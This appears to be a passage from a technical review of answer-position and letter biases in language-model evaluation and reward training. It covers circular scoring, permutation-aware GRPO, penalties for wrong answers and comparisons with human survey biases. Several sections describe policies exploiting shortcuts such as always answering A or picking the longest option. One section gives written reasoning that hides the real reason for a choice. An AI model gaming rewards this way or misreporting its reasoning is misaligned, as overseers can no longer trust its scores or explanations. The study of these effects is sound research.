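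Replacing the symbols avoids the out-of-sequence problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this with questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, showing the models only the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its avoidance of the first position evidently didn't depend on the symbols. It chose the last option 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, respectively, so the symbols did affect that preference.

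This differs from the 2023 finding that selection bias comes mainly from the option letters, and researchers still disagree about the main cause in general. How much the letters contribute probably varies between models and tasks, which is a reason to run the test on the policy in question instead of relying on earlier results.

An experimenter can also test every combination of several features. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that used all 32 combinations of five prompt features, each with two versions. GPT-4 chose a single position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when the researchers averaged over all 32 prompts. This design can also reveal interactions, such as a preference for the first position that appears only when the options are labeled with letters.

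### Changing the punctuation

Balancing the order of the options doesn't test for reliance on the rest of the format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images. It combined four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways of punctuating them (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways of separating the options into 48 formats, and rotated the options to control for order.

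The rankings still changed from format to format. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points between the two formats. On another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% across formats. This is partly because some models treat "(A" as a single token, so the token "A" that they must produce never appears in the list. Several of the models did much worse when this happened.

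A policy trained on one fixed template could come to depend on it. Rotating the options within that template wouldn't reveal the problem, so a format test should also include label styles and punctuation that the policy didn't see in training.

### Circular scoring

Circular scoring gives a model credit for a question only if it chooses the correct option in every rotation. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks each letter independently with a fixed probability. On a four-option question, its chance of earning credit is

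$$\pi_A\,\pi_B\,\pi_C\,\pi_D \le \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

Under circular scoring, a model that guesses scores highest when it chooses all four letters equally often. A model that always answers B scores zero, because the correct option is at B in only one of the four rotations. Ordinary scoring would give both models 25% on a balanced key. Circular scoring is much less strict with two options, where guessing can still score 25%.

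*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used circular scoring to check the effects of training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about how scenes change. On 261 questions about how a camera had moved between two pictures, the original model scored 26.4% under ordinary scoring but 0.4%, or one question, under circular scoring. It answered A 64% of the time and D 4% of the time. After supervised training and GRPO on camera-movement questions, it scored 55.9% under ordinary scoring and 36.0% under circular scoring.

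The training had also encouraged the model to spread its answers evenly across the letters. Removing a strong preference for A can raise ordinary accuracy by itself, but evenly spread guesses would still score only about 0.4% under circular scoring. Given the circular result, most of the model's improvement must come from the content of the questions or options.

The options' content could still include a shortcut, such as length. A policy that always picks the longest option scores as well under circular scoring as under ordinary scoring, because reordering the options doesn't change which one is longest. A model that knows nothing about the subject could therefore exceed the 0.4% limit, which applies only to models that ignore the options' content.

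Circular scoring also penalizes random errors heavily. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each rotation gets all four right only 66% of the time, even if it favors no position. A large gap between ordinary and circular scores therefore shows that the model's answers are unstable, but the letter counts are needed to show whether they favor a particular position.

Ovcharov used a less strict test that separates position preference from the use of content. He put the correct option in each of the four places in turn and added up the four accuracies. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the correct option in a given place equals how often it picks that place, so the four accuracies add up to 1. Any excess over 1 comes from the model's use of the content.

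With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its accuracies for the four positions added up to 1.43. Amazon's Nova Pro reached 1.09, which was compatible with the total of 1 expected by chance. GPT-5.6 had little position preference, the weakest of the three, but made the most use of the options, with accuracies that added up to 2.01. Reordering the options can expose a position preference, but an options-only test is needed to measure how much they reveal about the answer.

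### Testing differences and testing equivalence

Many evaluations shuffle the options once and compare accuracy. Ku (2026) did this in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, testing eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test, which has five options per question. The main comparison used 1,037 questions from ten published tests.

Because each model answers the same questions twice, its results should be compared in pairs. McNemar's test uses only the questions that a model gets right one time and wrong the other. It compares b, the number right only in the original order, with c, the number right only after shuffling. If shuffling makes no difference to accuracy on average, each of these questions is equally likely to count toward b or c.

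An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Ku set the threshold at two percentage points and counted a model's results as equivalent only if the data ruled out both a fall and a rise of more than that. For five of the eight models, the table shows how many of the three equivalence tests each model passed.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | b | c | McNemar p | Equivalence tests passed |
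| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.000 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 0.860 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 1.000 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 0.690 | 0 |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference. Any effect of this shuffle on GPT-5's overall accuracy was tiny, but the effect on the distilled 7B model could have been larger. A 90% confidence interval for the 7B model's change in accuracy, calculated from its b and c, runs from about −2.0 to +3.6 percentage points, which includes both zero and a rise of three points.

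A non-significant result can mean little when the test is small. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam, another distilled model, based on Llama 8B, scored 53.2% in the original order and 64.9% after shuffling, and even this gap of 11.7 points was not significant (p = 0.078). On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2% before shuffling and 63.1% after, so the gap was probably chance, but 77 questions were too few to show whether it was.

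Equal accuracy before and after shuffling doesn't rule out a letter preference, even with plenty of data. Suppose a policy always answers A, and the correct answers are spread evenly over five letters both before and after an independent shuffle. The policy gets 20% right in both orders. About 16% of the questions are right only in the original order, and another 16% are right only after shuffling. On 1,037 questions, b and c would each be about 166, and McNemar's test would find no significant difference.

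After shuffling, the two small distilled models changed between right and wrong on 25–30% of the questions. Ku attributes this to random variation, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. That alone isn't enough evidence, since a policy of always choosing A would produce the same balance. But two other results support Ku's explanation. The letters the models chose didn't differ significantly from an even spread. When the 7B model answered each question five times with the options in the same order, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions, so much of the change after shuffling could have happened without shuffling.

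### Why reading the reasoning is not enough

A model's written reasoning may not reveal a shortcut, because training on the final answer doesn't require the explanation to describe what determined the choice. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model trained with ordinary GRPO judged two replies to a question about why a very healthy man might go to the hospital every day. In the original order, the model chose A, saying it was more detailed. After the replies were swapped, the detailed reply was B. The model noted that B had more specific scenarios but still chose A, this time citing its structure.

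Each explanation seems reasonable by itself and neither mentions the order. Only the comparison between them exposes the inconsistency.

### A before-and-after protocol for a training run

A developer can combine these tests to find out how reward training changes a policy's answering habits. None of these studies followed the full protocol proposed below.

1. Set aside several hundred questions that the policy won't train on, leaving out those whose options refer to each other or include "none of the above". Use the same questions before and after training.
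2. Ask each question several times without its options, at both points, to estimate whether the policy knows the answer.
3. Ask each question with its options in the neighbour-balanced orders, so that the correct answer appears equally often in every place. Use the number of options from training and at least one unfamiliar number. The design works for any even number of options, so a ten-option question needs ten orders.
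4. On some of the questions, move the letters and the order separately, then change the symbols and punctuation.
5. Repeat one order with fresh samples to measure random variation.
6. Decide before the run how large a change would matter, and test for equivalence as well as difference.

The second step matters because letter counts depend on both how the policy guesses and how much it knows. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each letter is correct equally often. When the policy doesn't know the answer, it picks A 40% of the time, and training doesn't change this habit. If the policy knows 40% of the answers before training and 70% afterwards, A's share of all its answers falls from 34% to 29.5%. Measured by A's excess over 25%, the bias appears to have halved, even though the policy guesses as it did before.

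The cleanest comparison uses questions the policy didn't know either before or after training. The developer should report separately on questions the policy learned during training, questions it forgot and questions it knew throughout. Sorting questions by free-text answers is imperfect, because some stems make no sense without options and graders sometimes misjudge the answers.

The test also needs enough questions whose answers the policy doesn't know. With one answer to each of 400 such questions, the estimated share of A answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Asking each question with its options in four orders usually narrows this margin, but not as much as asking 1,600 separate questions would, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. The confidence intervals should treat each question as one unit, as Ovcharov's do.

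Testing models with a different number of options than they saw in training reveals habits that the training format hides. For example, Guo and colleagues' models favoured A and B on ten-option questions after training on two-option questions. The protocol would show whether that shift was present on questions the models couldn't answer, and whether the models preferred the letters A and B or the first two positions when letters and positions were varied separately.

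Even then, a difference between the two measurements doesn't show which part of the training caused it. To find the cause, the developer needs a comparison run that starts from the same model and differs in one respect, such as a shuffled key or open-ended versions of the same questions. Each setup also needs several random seeds, because Mishra and colleagues' three runs of one small model recovered from the always-A habit to very different degrees.

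## Counterbalancing and other changes to the training set-up

Survey researchers randomise the order of options so that position doesn't bias the totals. A respondent who always takes the first option still does so, but those choices are now spread evenly across the options. Shuffling the options in training questions is meant to change how much reward a habit brings. If the correct answer appears equally often at every letter, always answering A succeeds no more often than any other way of guessing, so it brings no extra reward. An existing preference for A can still survive, because switching to another way of guessing brings no extra reward either.

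### Shuffling

A developer can shuffle each question's options once or draw a new order every time the question comes up. Drawing a new order each time is safer when training makes several passes over the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their Med-RLVR model for ten passes. With a fixed order, each question would appear ten times with the same correct letter, and the policy could learn to link the stem to the letter. New orders break that link, although the policy can still memorise the text of the correct option.

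Reshuffling the answer options on every pass through the training data also keeps chance imbalances from lasting, because the letters that are correct slightly too often change from pass to pass. After one random shuffle of 10,000 four-option questions, the share of questions for which a given letter is correct is typically within about half a percentage point of 25%. With 500 questions, it is typically off by about two points.

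Shuffling the options does not change their content, so length cues and weak distractors remain as useful to a policy as before. Blind guesses also succeed as often as before. Rewarding them no longer favours a particular letter, but it still adds noise to the updates.

Some option lists can't be shuffled freely. An option such as "both A and C" becomes wrong or meaningless when the letters move, but this can be fixed by replacing the letters with the texts they refer to. "All of the above" and "none of the above" make sense only at the end, and a policy can recognise them by their wording wherever they are, so their effect on training depends on how often they are correct. If "none of the above" were never correct, a policy could learn to ignore it and guess among five options instead of six. If it were correct half the time, a policy could learn to choose it whenever it appeared. Making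 it correct on about 1/n of the n-option questions that contain it removes both incentives.

### Comparing rollouts across option orders

Ordinary GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt. If a developer includes a question with its options in five different orders, GRPO treats the versions as five unrelated questions. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues' permutation-aware GRPO compares rollouts across all the versions. For a four-option question, they take four rotations and one reversed order, sample eight rollouts for each, and calculate a single mean and standard deviation over all 40.

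The effect is clearest for a policy that always answers A. Suppose the correct answer starts at A, and consider only the accuracy reward.

| Order | Letter of the correct answer | Correct rollouts | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, shared baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A | 8 of 8 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Each of the other four | D, C, B and D | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.5 |

Ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal here, because all eight rollouts within each order earn the same reward. With the shared baseline, the update makes A more likely where it is correct and less likely where it isn't. The advantages add up to zero, so the update doesn't favor or penalize the letter A overall, and the policy can make both changes only by using the content. In principle, this would help a policy recover from the always-A habit that Mishra and colleagues produced, although nobody has tested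 the method on such a policy.

The five orders are slightly unbalanced because an answer that starts at A appears at D twice, and one that starts at B appears at C twice. If the original key is balanced, the imbalance cancels out. But if B were correct on half the original questions, C would be correct on 30% of the reordered ones. It is therefore worth shuffling each question's options before building the five orders.

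### Rewarding agreement

The second part of the method rewards agreement. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with smaller terms for format and length. Each rollout also earns 1 if it chooses the most common option among the 40 and −1 otherwise. When two options tie for most common, every rollout gets −1. In two-response judging tasks, the program instead pairs rollouts from the two orders and rewards each pair that picks the same response.

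This could entrench a wrong answer that the policy gives consistently. In an invented example, a group of ten rollouts is spread over five orders. Six choose Sydney as the capital of Australia, three choose Canberra and one chooses Perth. The table shows the advantages for different weights on the agreement reward, ignoring format and length.

| Weight on agreement | Canberra (3 rollouts) | Sydney (6 rollouts) | Perth (1 rollout) |
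| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | +1.33 | −0.33 | −2.00 |
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −2.24 |

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used a weight of 1 for their main results. At that weight, the correct minority and the wrong majority get the same advantage. Canberra gains 1 for accuracy and loses 1 for disagreeing, while Sydney loses 1 for accuracy and gains 1 for agreeing. Without the Perth rollout, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. At a weight of 2, training favours Sydney.

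If Canberra is the most common answer, an agreement reward with a weight of 1 changes almost nothing. Correct rollouts earn 2 and the rest earn −2, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and −1. For four-option questions, the agreement reward therefore matters mainly when the most common answer is wrong, where it weakens the correction. This follows from the published formula, but measuring the damage in practice requires experiments.

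### Gains and losses from the permutation-aware method

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO trained on the same reordered questions. Their method improved permutation consistency in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results, in percent, for GPQA's difficult science questions. "Majority vote" is the share of questions for which a model's most frequently chosen option across all 24 orders was correct.

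| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, permutation-aware | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, permutation-aware | Majority vote, ordinary | Majority vote, permutation-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 32.1 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 42.3 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 43.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 54.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The most striking result is the 12.9-point rise in Qwen3-8B's majority-vote accuracy, but that vote requires asking the model 24 times. Its ordinary accuracy, from asking once, rose by only 1.9 points.

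Qwen3-8B was also consistent when it was wrong. After permutation-aware training, its most common answer was wrong on 43.3% of the questions. The questions where its most common answer was right can contribute at most 42.3 points, the total accuracy, to the consistency score of 72.4, so the others must contribute at least 30.1. On those questions, the model therefore gave the same wrong answer in at least about 70% of the orders on average.

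The judging benchmarks allow a more direct check. Each question has two responses, so the share of questions that a model got wrong in both orders is the share on which it was consistent minus the share that it got right in both orders.

| Wrong in both orders (%) | Llama, ordinary | Llama, permutation-aware | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, permutation-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 15.2 | 16.3 | 13.2 | 14.4 |
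| PreferenceBench | 8.8 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| RewardBench | 15.4 | 20.4 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| JudgeBench | unclear | unclear | 27.8 | 24.7 |

Stable errors rose in five of these seven comparisons. On RewardBench, most of the added consistency came from wrong answers. Llama's consistency improved by 5.8 points and Qwen3-8B's by 2.2, but only 0.8 and 0.4 of those points, respectively, came from questions they got right in both orders. In the five comparisons on the other benchmarks, stable correct answers rose more than stable errors, so the method usually helped on balance.

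Llama's JudgeBench entry is unclear because the published figures conflict. When a model changes its choice after a swap, it can be right in only one of the two orders. Given Llama's other scores, its accuracy can't exceed 53.3%, but the paper reports 57.1%. Some Qwen3-32B figures have the same problem.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time, by training Llama with each part of the method separately. The table shows their results averaged over the six benchmarks other than JudgeBench.

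| Training | Average consistency | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| With the agreement reward | 79.3 | 68.9 |
| With the shared baseline | 79.7 | 69.6 |
| With both | 81.7 | 70.7 |

The agreement reward alone made the model more consistent but not more accurate, which fits the worked example. The shared baseline improved both consistency and accuracy, and combining the two had a larger benefit than the sum of their separate effects. However, the shared baseline may also cause stable errors. On RewardBench, Llama's rate of stable errors rose from 15.4% to 17.1% with the agreement reward alone and to 17.6% with the shared baseline alone.

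Some scores were lower than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 86.8% to 84.4%, and Qwen3-32B's on JudgeBench fell from 61.4% to 59.4%. Llama's accuracy became more even across the answer letters on six benchmarks but less even on JudgeBench, where the standard deviation rose from 6.0 to 9.2 points.

Training on all 24 answer orders instead of five raised Llama's majority-vote accuracy on TinyMMLU only from 75% to 77% and took nearly five times the computation. A lower agreement weight looks like a sensible precaution for questions a policy usually gets wrong. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 left Llama's GPQA accuracy unchanged and lowered its consistency by 0.6 points.

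### Rewarding an even spread of letters

Fan and colleagues tried to prevent letter preferences by penalising uneven use of the letters. In the reinforcement-learning stage of WOVEN, each rollout's reward was

$$\text{reward} = \text{match} - 0.1 \times \text{KL}(\text{recent letters} \parallel \text{even spread})$$

where "match" is 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence measures how far the last 64 letters the policy chose depart from an even spread over A, B, C and D. It is zero when each letter appears 16 times. If all 64 are A, it is about 1.39, which costs a rollout 0.14 points.

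The penalty is small compared with the point for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify it. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the accuracy rewards are identical and only the penalty differs. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns differences of a few thousandths of a point into full-sized advantages. Some of those differences depend on the order in which the program happens to score the rollouts.

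The results don't show whether the penalty works, because every reinforcement-learning run used it. The models had also been through supervised training that showed each question with its options in four orders. This table gives scores for the model trained on questions about camera movement, under circular scoring, which requires a correct answer in every rotation of the options.

| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised training | After GRPO with the penalty |
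| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT (two options) | 39.3 | 64.7 | 58.7 |
| ActionEQA (four options) | 25.6 | 32.8 | 35.5 |
| SPAR-Bench (four options) | 0.4 | 30.7 | 36.0 |

SAT here is a test of spatial reasoning. Most of the improvement came before the penalty was in use, and GRPO with the penalty did not always make the letter shares more even. For a model trained on all the WOVEN data, the letter shares on SPAR-Bench ranged from 23.0% to 27.2% after supervised training and from 19.9% to 31.4% after GRPO.

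Balancing the answer letters also doesn't explain the gains in accuracy. In a separate supervised experiment, Fan and colleagues kept the questions, images and letter balance but scrambled which camera movement went with which outcome. The model trained on the scrambled data scored 27.5% on SPAR-Bench under ordinary scoring, close to the original model's 26.4%. The model trained on the true answers scored 54.9%.

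A target of equal letter use assumes that the correct answers in each window are spread evenly across the letters, which may be false even when the key is balanced overall. WOVEN's trainer sampled eight rollouts per question, so if the program scores them together, a window of 64 letters covers only eight questions. A policy that answered all eight correctly would use the letters evenly only if each letter was the correct answer exactly twice, which happens about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the trainer would penalise the policy even though every answer was correct. A longer window would reduce this problem, as would comparing the policy's letters with the correct letters for the same questions.

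The assumption that answers should be evenly spread does more harm when the labels have meanings, such as "yes" and "no". If 90% of the patients in a dataset don't have a disease, an accurate model should answer "no" about 90% of the time, and a penalty for uneven answers would push it towards false positives. Even totals across a dataset can also hide biases that cancel out, such as favouring A in mathematics and D in law.

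### Varying the number of options

Policies can overfit to the number of options they see in training, so Guo and colleagues also tried training on a mix, with equal shares of questions having two, four, six, eight and ten options. The table compares the percentage accuracy from this mix with that from training on a single number of options.

| Training questions | Llama, all five tests | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, all five tests | Qwen2, 10-option test |
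| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed lengths | 66.02 | 57.56 | 58.76 | 49.01 |
| Best single length overall | 66.06 | 57.87 | 59.20 | 48.57 |
| Average of the five single lengths | 65.25 | 56.66 | 58.62 | 48.67 |

The best single length was six options for Llama and four for Qwen2. Mixing lengths did slightly worse than the best single length and beat the average one by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.1 for Qwen2. Mixing is a reasonable default when the developer doesn't know which format the model will be used with, though one run per setting isn't enough to establish differences this small.

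Mixing option lists of different lengths also skews how often each letter is correct. Even if the correct answers are evenly spread within each length, A and B are each correct on about 23% of questions, while I and J are each correct on 2%, because they appear only in the longest lists. A policy can avoid a bias by adjusting its guesses to the length of the list. If it instead learns one preference for all lengths, it will favour A and B on ten-option questions. Guo and colleagues did not report letter counts for the mixed training, so it is unclear which happens. Labelling some short lists with later letters, such as F and J, would even out the answer key but give the policy unusual-looking lists.

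Generated distractors can also lengthen short option lists to match a longer test. Earlier results showed that this recovered much of the accuracy lost by cutting questions to two options. Guo and colleagues also started from four options, the usual number in exams, and compared distractor generators on the ten-option test.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four original | 56.19 | 48.57 |
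| Expanded to ten by the model being trained | 56.72 | 50.60 |
| Expanded to ten by Qwen2.5-32B | 56.63 | 50.59 |
| Expanded to ten by GPT-OSS-120B | 56.44 | 51.00 |
| Ten original | 58.61 | 50.07 |

Expansion raised Qwen2's score by two points or more but Llama's by only about half a point. The larger generators had no clear advantage, which suggests that the benefit came from the longer list and not from knowledge in the new distractors. Llama evidently benefited from something in the original distractors.

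Under the expansion prompt, new options must be plausible but clearly incorrect. Each question gains six options, and any of them could also be correct by mistake. The published description of the procedure includes a step to clean up the new options' formatting but no separate check for a second correct answer. Iterative Distractor Curation, the same team's method for strengthening distractors, does include such a check.

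### Removing the options

Open-ended questions have no letters or positions for a model to prefer and no distractors to eliminate. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of converting medical exam questions for training: removing the options from every question, removing them after discarding unsuitable questions, and having a language model rewrite each question as a fill-in-the-blank or short-answer item. The averages below cover five medical benchmarks, of which four are multiple choice and one, PubMedQA, asks for short answers.

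| Training questions | Qwen2, average | Llama, average | Qwen2, PubMedQA | Llama, PubMedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89 | 49.45 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Options removed | 40.83 | 50.46 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Unsuitable questions discarded, then options removed | 40.89 | 50.91 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36 | 50.49 | 71.2 | 78.8 |

Converting the questions to an open format raised Llama's average by 1.0 to 1.5 points but did not improve Qwen2's. These results are notable because most of the tests were multiple choice, which put the converted training at a disadvantage. Models can evidently learn medicine from open questions and still use it to answer multiple-choice ones. But both models averaged higher after training on the original format with stronger distractors, so removing the options wasn't the most effective change in this experiment.

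The decimals also overstate how precise these comparisons are. When Guo and colleagues repeated ordinary multiple-choice training, its scores were lower on average, and every conversion method looks better by one to two points against those scores. The conversions have no published repeats.

Many exam questions can't be converted. The filter in the second method rejects any stem containing "which of the following" and any question that asks for the best of several defensible answers. It accepts "What is the most likely diagnosis?" because that question has a specific answer even without the list of options. It would reject the pregnancy question for both reasons. A doctor could name several acceptable antibiotics, and only the list narrows them down to one.

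Rewriting can make some of these questions usable, but each one requires a model call. To preserve the meaning, the prompt instructs the model to keep every clinical detail and change only the final question. Checking medical answers also takes more than a text comparison, because the same disease can have different names, such as giant cell arteritis and temporal arteritis.

### Penalising wrong answers

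Exams have an old remedy for guessing, called formula scoring or negative marking. A correct answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer among n options loses 1/(n − 1) points. The expected score from a blind guess is then

$$\frac{1}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{1}{n-1} = 0$$

On a four-option question, the penalty for a wrong answer is a third of a point. An examinee who rules out two options and guesses between the others still gains a third of a point on average, so the scheme removes the expected gain from blind guessing but not from guessing after elimination.

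Penalizing wrong answers works in exams because students can leave a question blank. Under most RLVR rules, a policy has to name a letter to get the accuracy reward, so a penalty has little effect. If every rollout in a group gives a valid letter, changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1/3 rescales and shifts all the rewards in the same way. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

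The penalty does have an effect when some rollouts break the required format. In the eight-rollout example for the pregnancy question, three rollouts were correct, four were wrong and one left out the answer tags. With six options, formula scoring would give each wrong answer −0.2. The advantage of a wrong letter would fall from −0.38 to −0.50, and the advantage of the badly formatted response would rise from −1.89 to −1.63. The penalty therefore reduces the benefit of following the format, but it doesn't distinguish guesses from reasoned answers.

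In Med-RLVR, which offered no option to abstain, a penalty for wrong answers slightly reduced accuracy and made early answers more common. Zhang and colleagues don't report the figures or the size of the penalty. They also used an algorithm other than GRPO, so the GRPO calculation doesn't explain their result. Their result is still the only direct training evidence here, and it doesn't support using penalties.

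A developer could add "I don't know" as a valid answer worth zero. If a wrong answer costs c points and the policy is right with probability p, answering pays on average only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer puts the threshold for answering at 25%, a penalty of one point at 50%, and a penalty of three points at 75%. Higher thresholds discourage guessing after elimination as well as blind guessing. But at a threshold of 50% or 75%, a policy that is right 40% of the time on a topic would learn to abstain from it, including on questions it could have learned to answer with more practice. Once every rollout in a group abstains, GRPO gets no signal from that question.

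Evidence on how current models react to such rules comes mainly from testing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied six alternative scoring schemes from education to 31 language models. Negative marking produced much the same ranking as ordinary accuracy. The GPT models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older model from Cohere, often did. On the easier benchmarks, almost no model abstained often. If a model seldom abstains, reinforcement learning has few abstentions to reward, so a developer might first have to teach the model to abstain using examples.

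Confidence-based marking, another of the six schemes, asks for a confidence level with each answer. Low confidence earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, medium confidence earns 2 or −2, and high confidence earns 3 or −6. Medium confidence gives the highest expected score when the chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and high confidence does above that. A lucky guess honestly marked as low confidence would therefore earn less than a correct answer the model had good reason to trust.

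Elimination scoring rewards partial knowledge directly. The model eliminates options and scores the fraction of distractors it eliminated, or zero if it eliminated the correct answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Paris and Tokyo. A model that can rule out only Paris and Tokyo scores two thirds of a point by eliminating them. If it also guesses which of Canberra and Sydney to eliminate, it scores one point half the time and zero otherwise, for an average of half a point, so it does better to stop at two. Under the usual reward, it would have to guess between Canberra and Sydney. *Check The Scoreboard* used these schemes only to evaluate models, so their effect as training rewards is untested. A policy rewarded for elimination could still learn to eliminate the shortest options regardless of their content.

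## Where model response biases differ from human ones

Survey researchers and examiners developed counterbalancing, negative marking and elimination scoring for people. These methods can work on models even if the models' biases have different causes, since shuffling the answers cancels a preference for the first position whatever produced it. Explanations of human biases don't carry over to models as easily. If models favoured certain answers for the same reasons as people, human research would help predict which questions and models are most at risk. Researchers have tested whether models' biases resemble people's by giving models survey-style questions, many of which have no correct answer.

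### An early comparison

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. They made 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original and a changed version, and sampled 50 answers to each question from each model. Some pairs tested five biases known from human surveys:

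- acquiescence;
- response-order effects;
- different answers when a question asks about forbidding something instead of allowing it;
- a shift away from the middle option when the list also offers "don't know";
- a shift towards mild opinions when the list has no middle option.

In the other pairs, the changed version had only misspellings, such as a wrong letter or scrambled letters inside a word. Research on word recognition suggests that people read past these.

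No model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and every model reacted to some of the misspellings. To test acquiescence, the researchers replaced a neutral choice with a leading question, such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" The table shows average changes in how often a model chose the suggested answer on these questions. The figures appear to be percentage points, because some averages in the study exceed 50, the number of samples per question.

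| Model | Leading question | Largest change from misspellings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | −11.9 | −9.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | +7.3 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | +11.1 | −5.3 (not significant) |
| Solar, a fine-tuned Llama-2-70B | +18.5 | +2.6 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +5.5 | −28.7 |

Six of the nine models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, as people do. But scrambled letters changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answers about five times as much as the leading question did, so its shift towards agreement is weak evidence that it has a human-like habit of agreeing.

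Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected direction of each bias from earlier research. They did not give the changed questions to people, so they can't compare the size of the biases in people and models.

Their response-order results don't clearly show a direction either. The published formula subtracts how often a model chose the first option in the original list from how often it chose the last option when the list was reversed. The researchers say they translated the reversed answers back to the original order. If so, both options were at the top when the model chose them, and a model that always answered A would score zero. Without the translation, a positive score would mean recency, a preference for later options, but the paper treats it as primacy, the preference for early options expected of people reading a list. The score was positive for all three base Llama 2 models and negative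 for most of the others, so the models evidently differed, but the formula doesn't show which ones favoured early options.

### Response order in newer models

The direction of the bias was clearer in later work by Jens Rupprecht's team, which found recency bias in all nine models tested (summarised in *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

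The largest comparable ratio for people in the 1984 child-qualities survey was about 2.6, for good manners. But a ratio can make a small change look large. An option that becomes 20 times as popular could have risen from 0.1% to 2% or from 4% to 80%. The summary doesn't give the percentages, so its ratio can't be compared with the average recency effect of 2.2 percentage points in telephone surveys.

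The title of the original study calls these biases "human-like", and people do also change their answers when the options move. But people who read a list usually favour early options, while these models, which received written lists, favoured late ones. People who hear a list can also favour late options, and a model, like a listener, receives words in sequence. The bias could still have a different cause in models. The usual explanation for listeners relies on memory and on the pause after the last option, but a language model can refer directly to earlier words in its prompt and has no such pause.

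Position bias in models has no single typical direction. In the MMLU tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, sometimes identical ones. Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first. These tasks differ from Rupprecht's survey questions in subject, number of options and scoring, so the results don't show which difference reversed the preference.

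### Saying yes and saying no

Acquiescence is easier to compare across studies because a single measure fits several of them. Take a statement and its opposite, add the shares of "yes" answers to the two, and subtract 1:

$$\text{yes excess} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{statement}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{opposite}) - 1$$

A consistent respondent scores 0, one who always says yes scores +1, and one who always says no scores −1. Schuman and Presser's two statements about the causes of crime drew 60% and 57% agreement, which gives a score of +0.17.

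Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun used a neutral wording, for example asking whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and compared it with "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table gives results for the 3,394 English questions, calculated from the published counts.

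| Model | First option, neutral question | Yes, plain question | Yes, "agree" | Yes, "disagree" | Yes excess |
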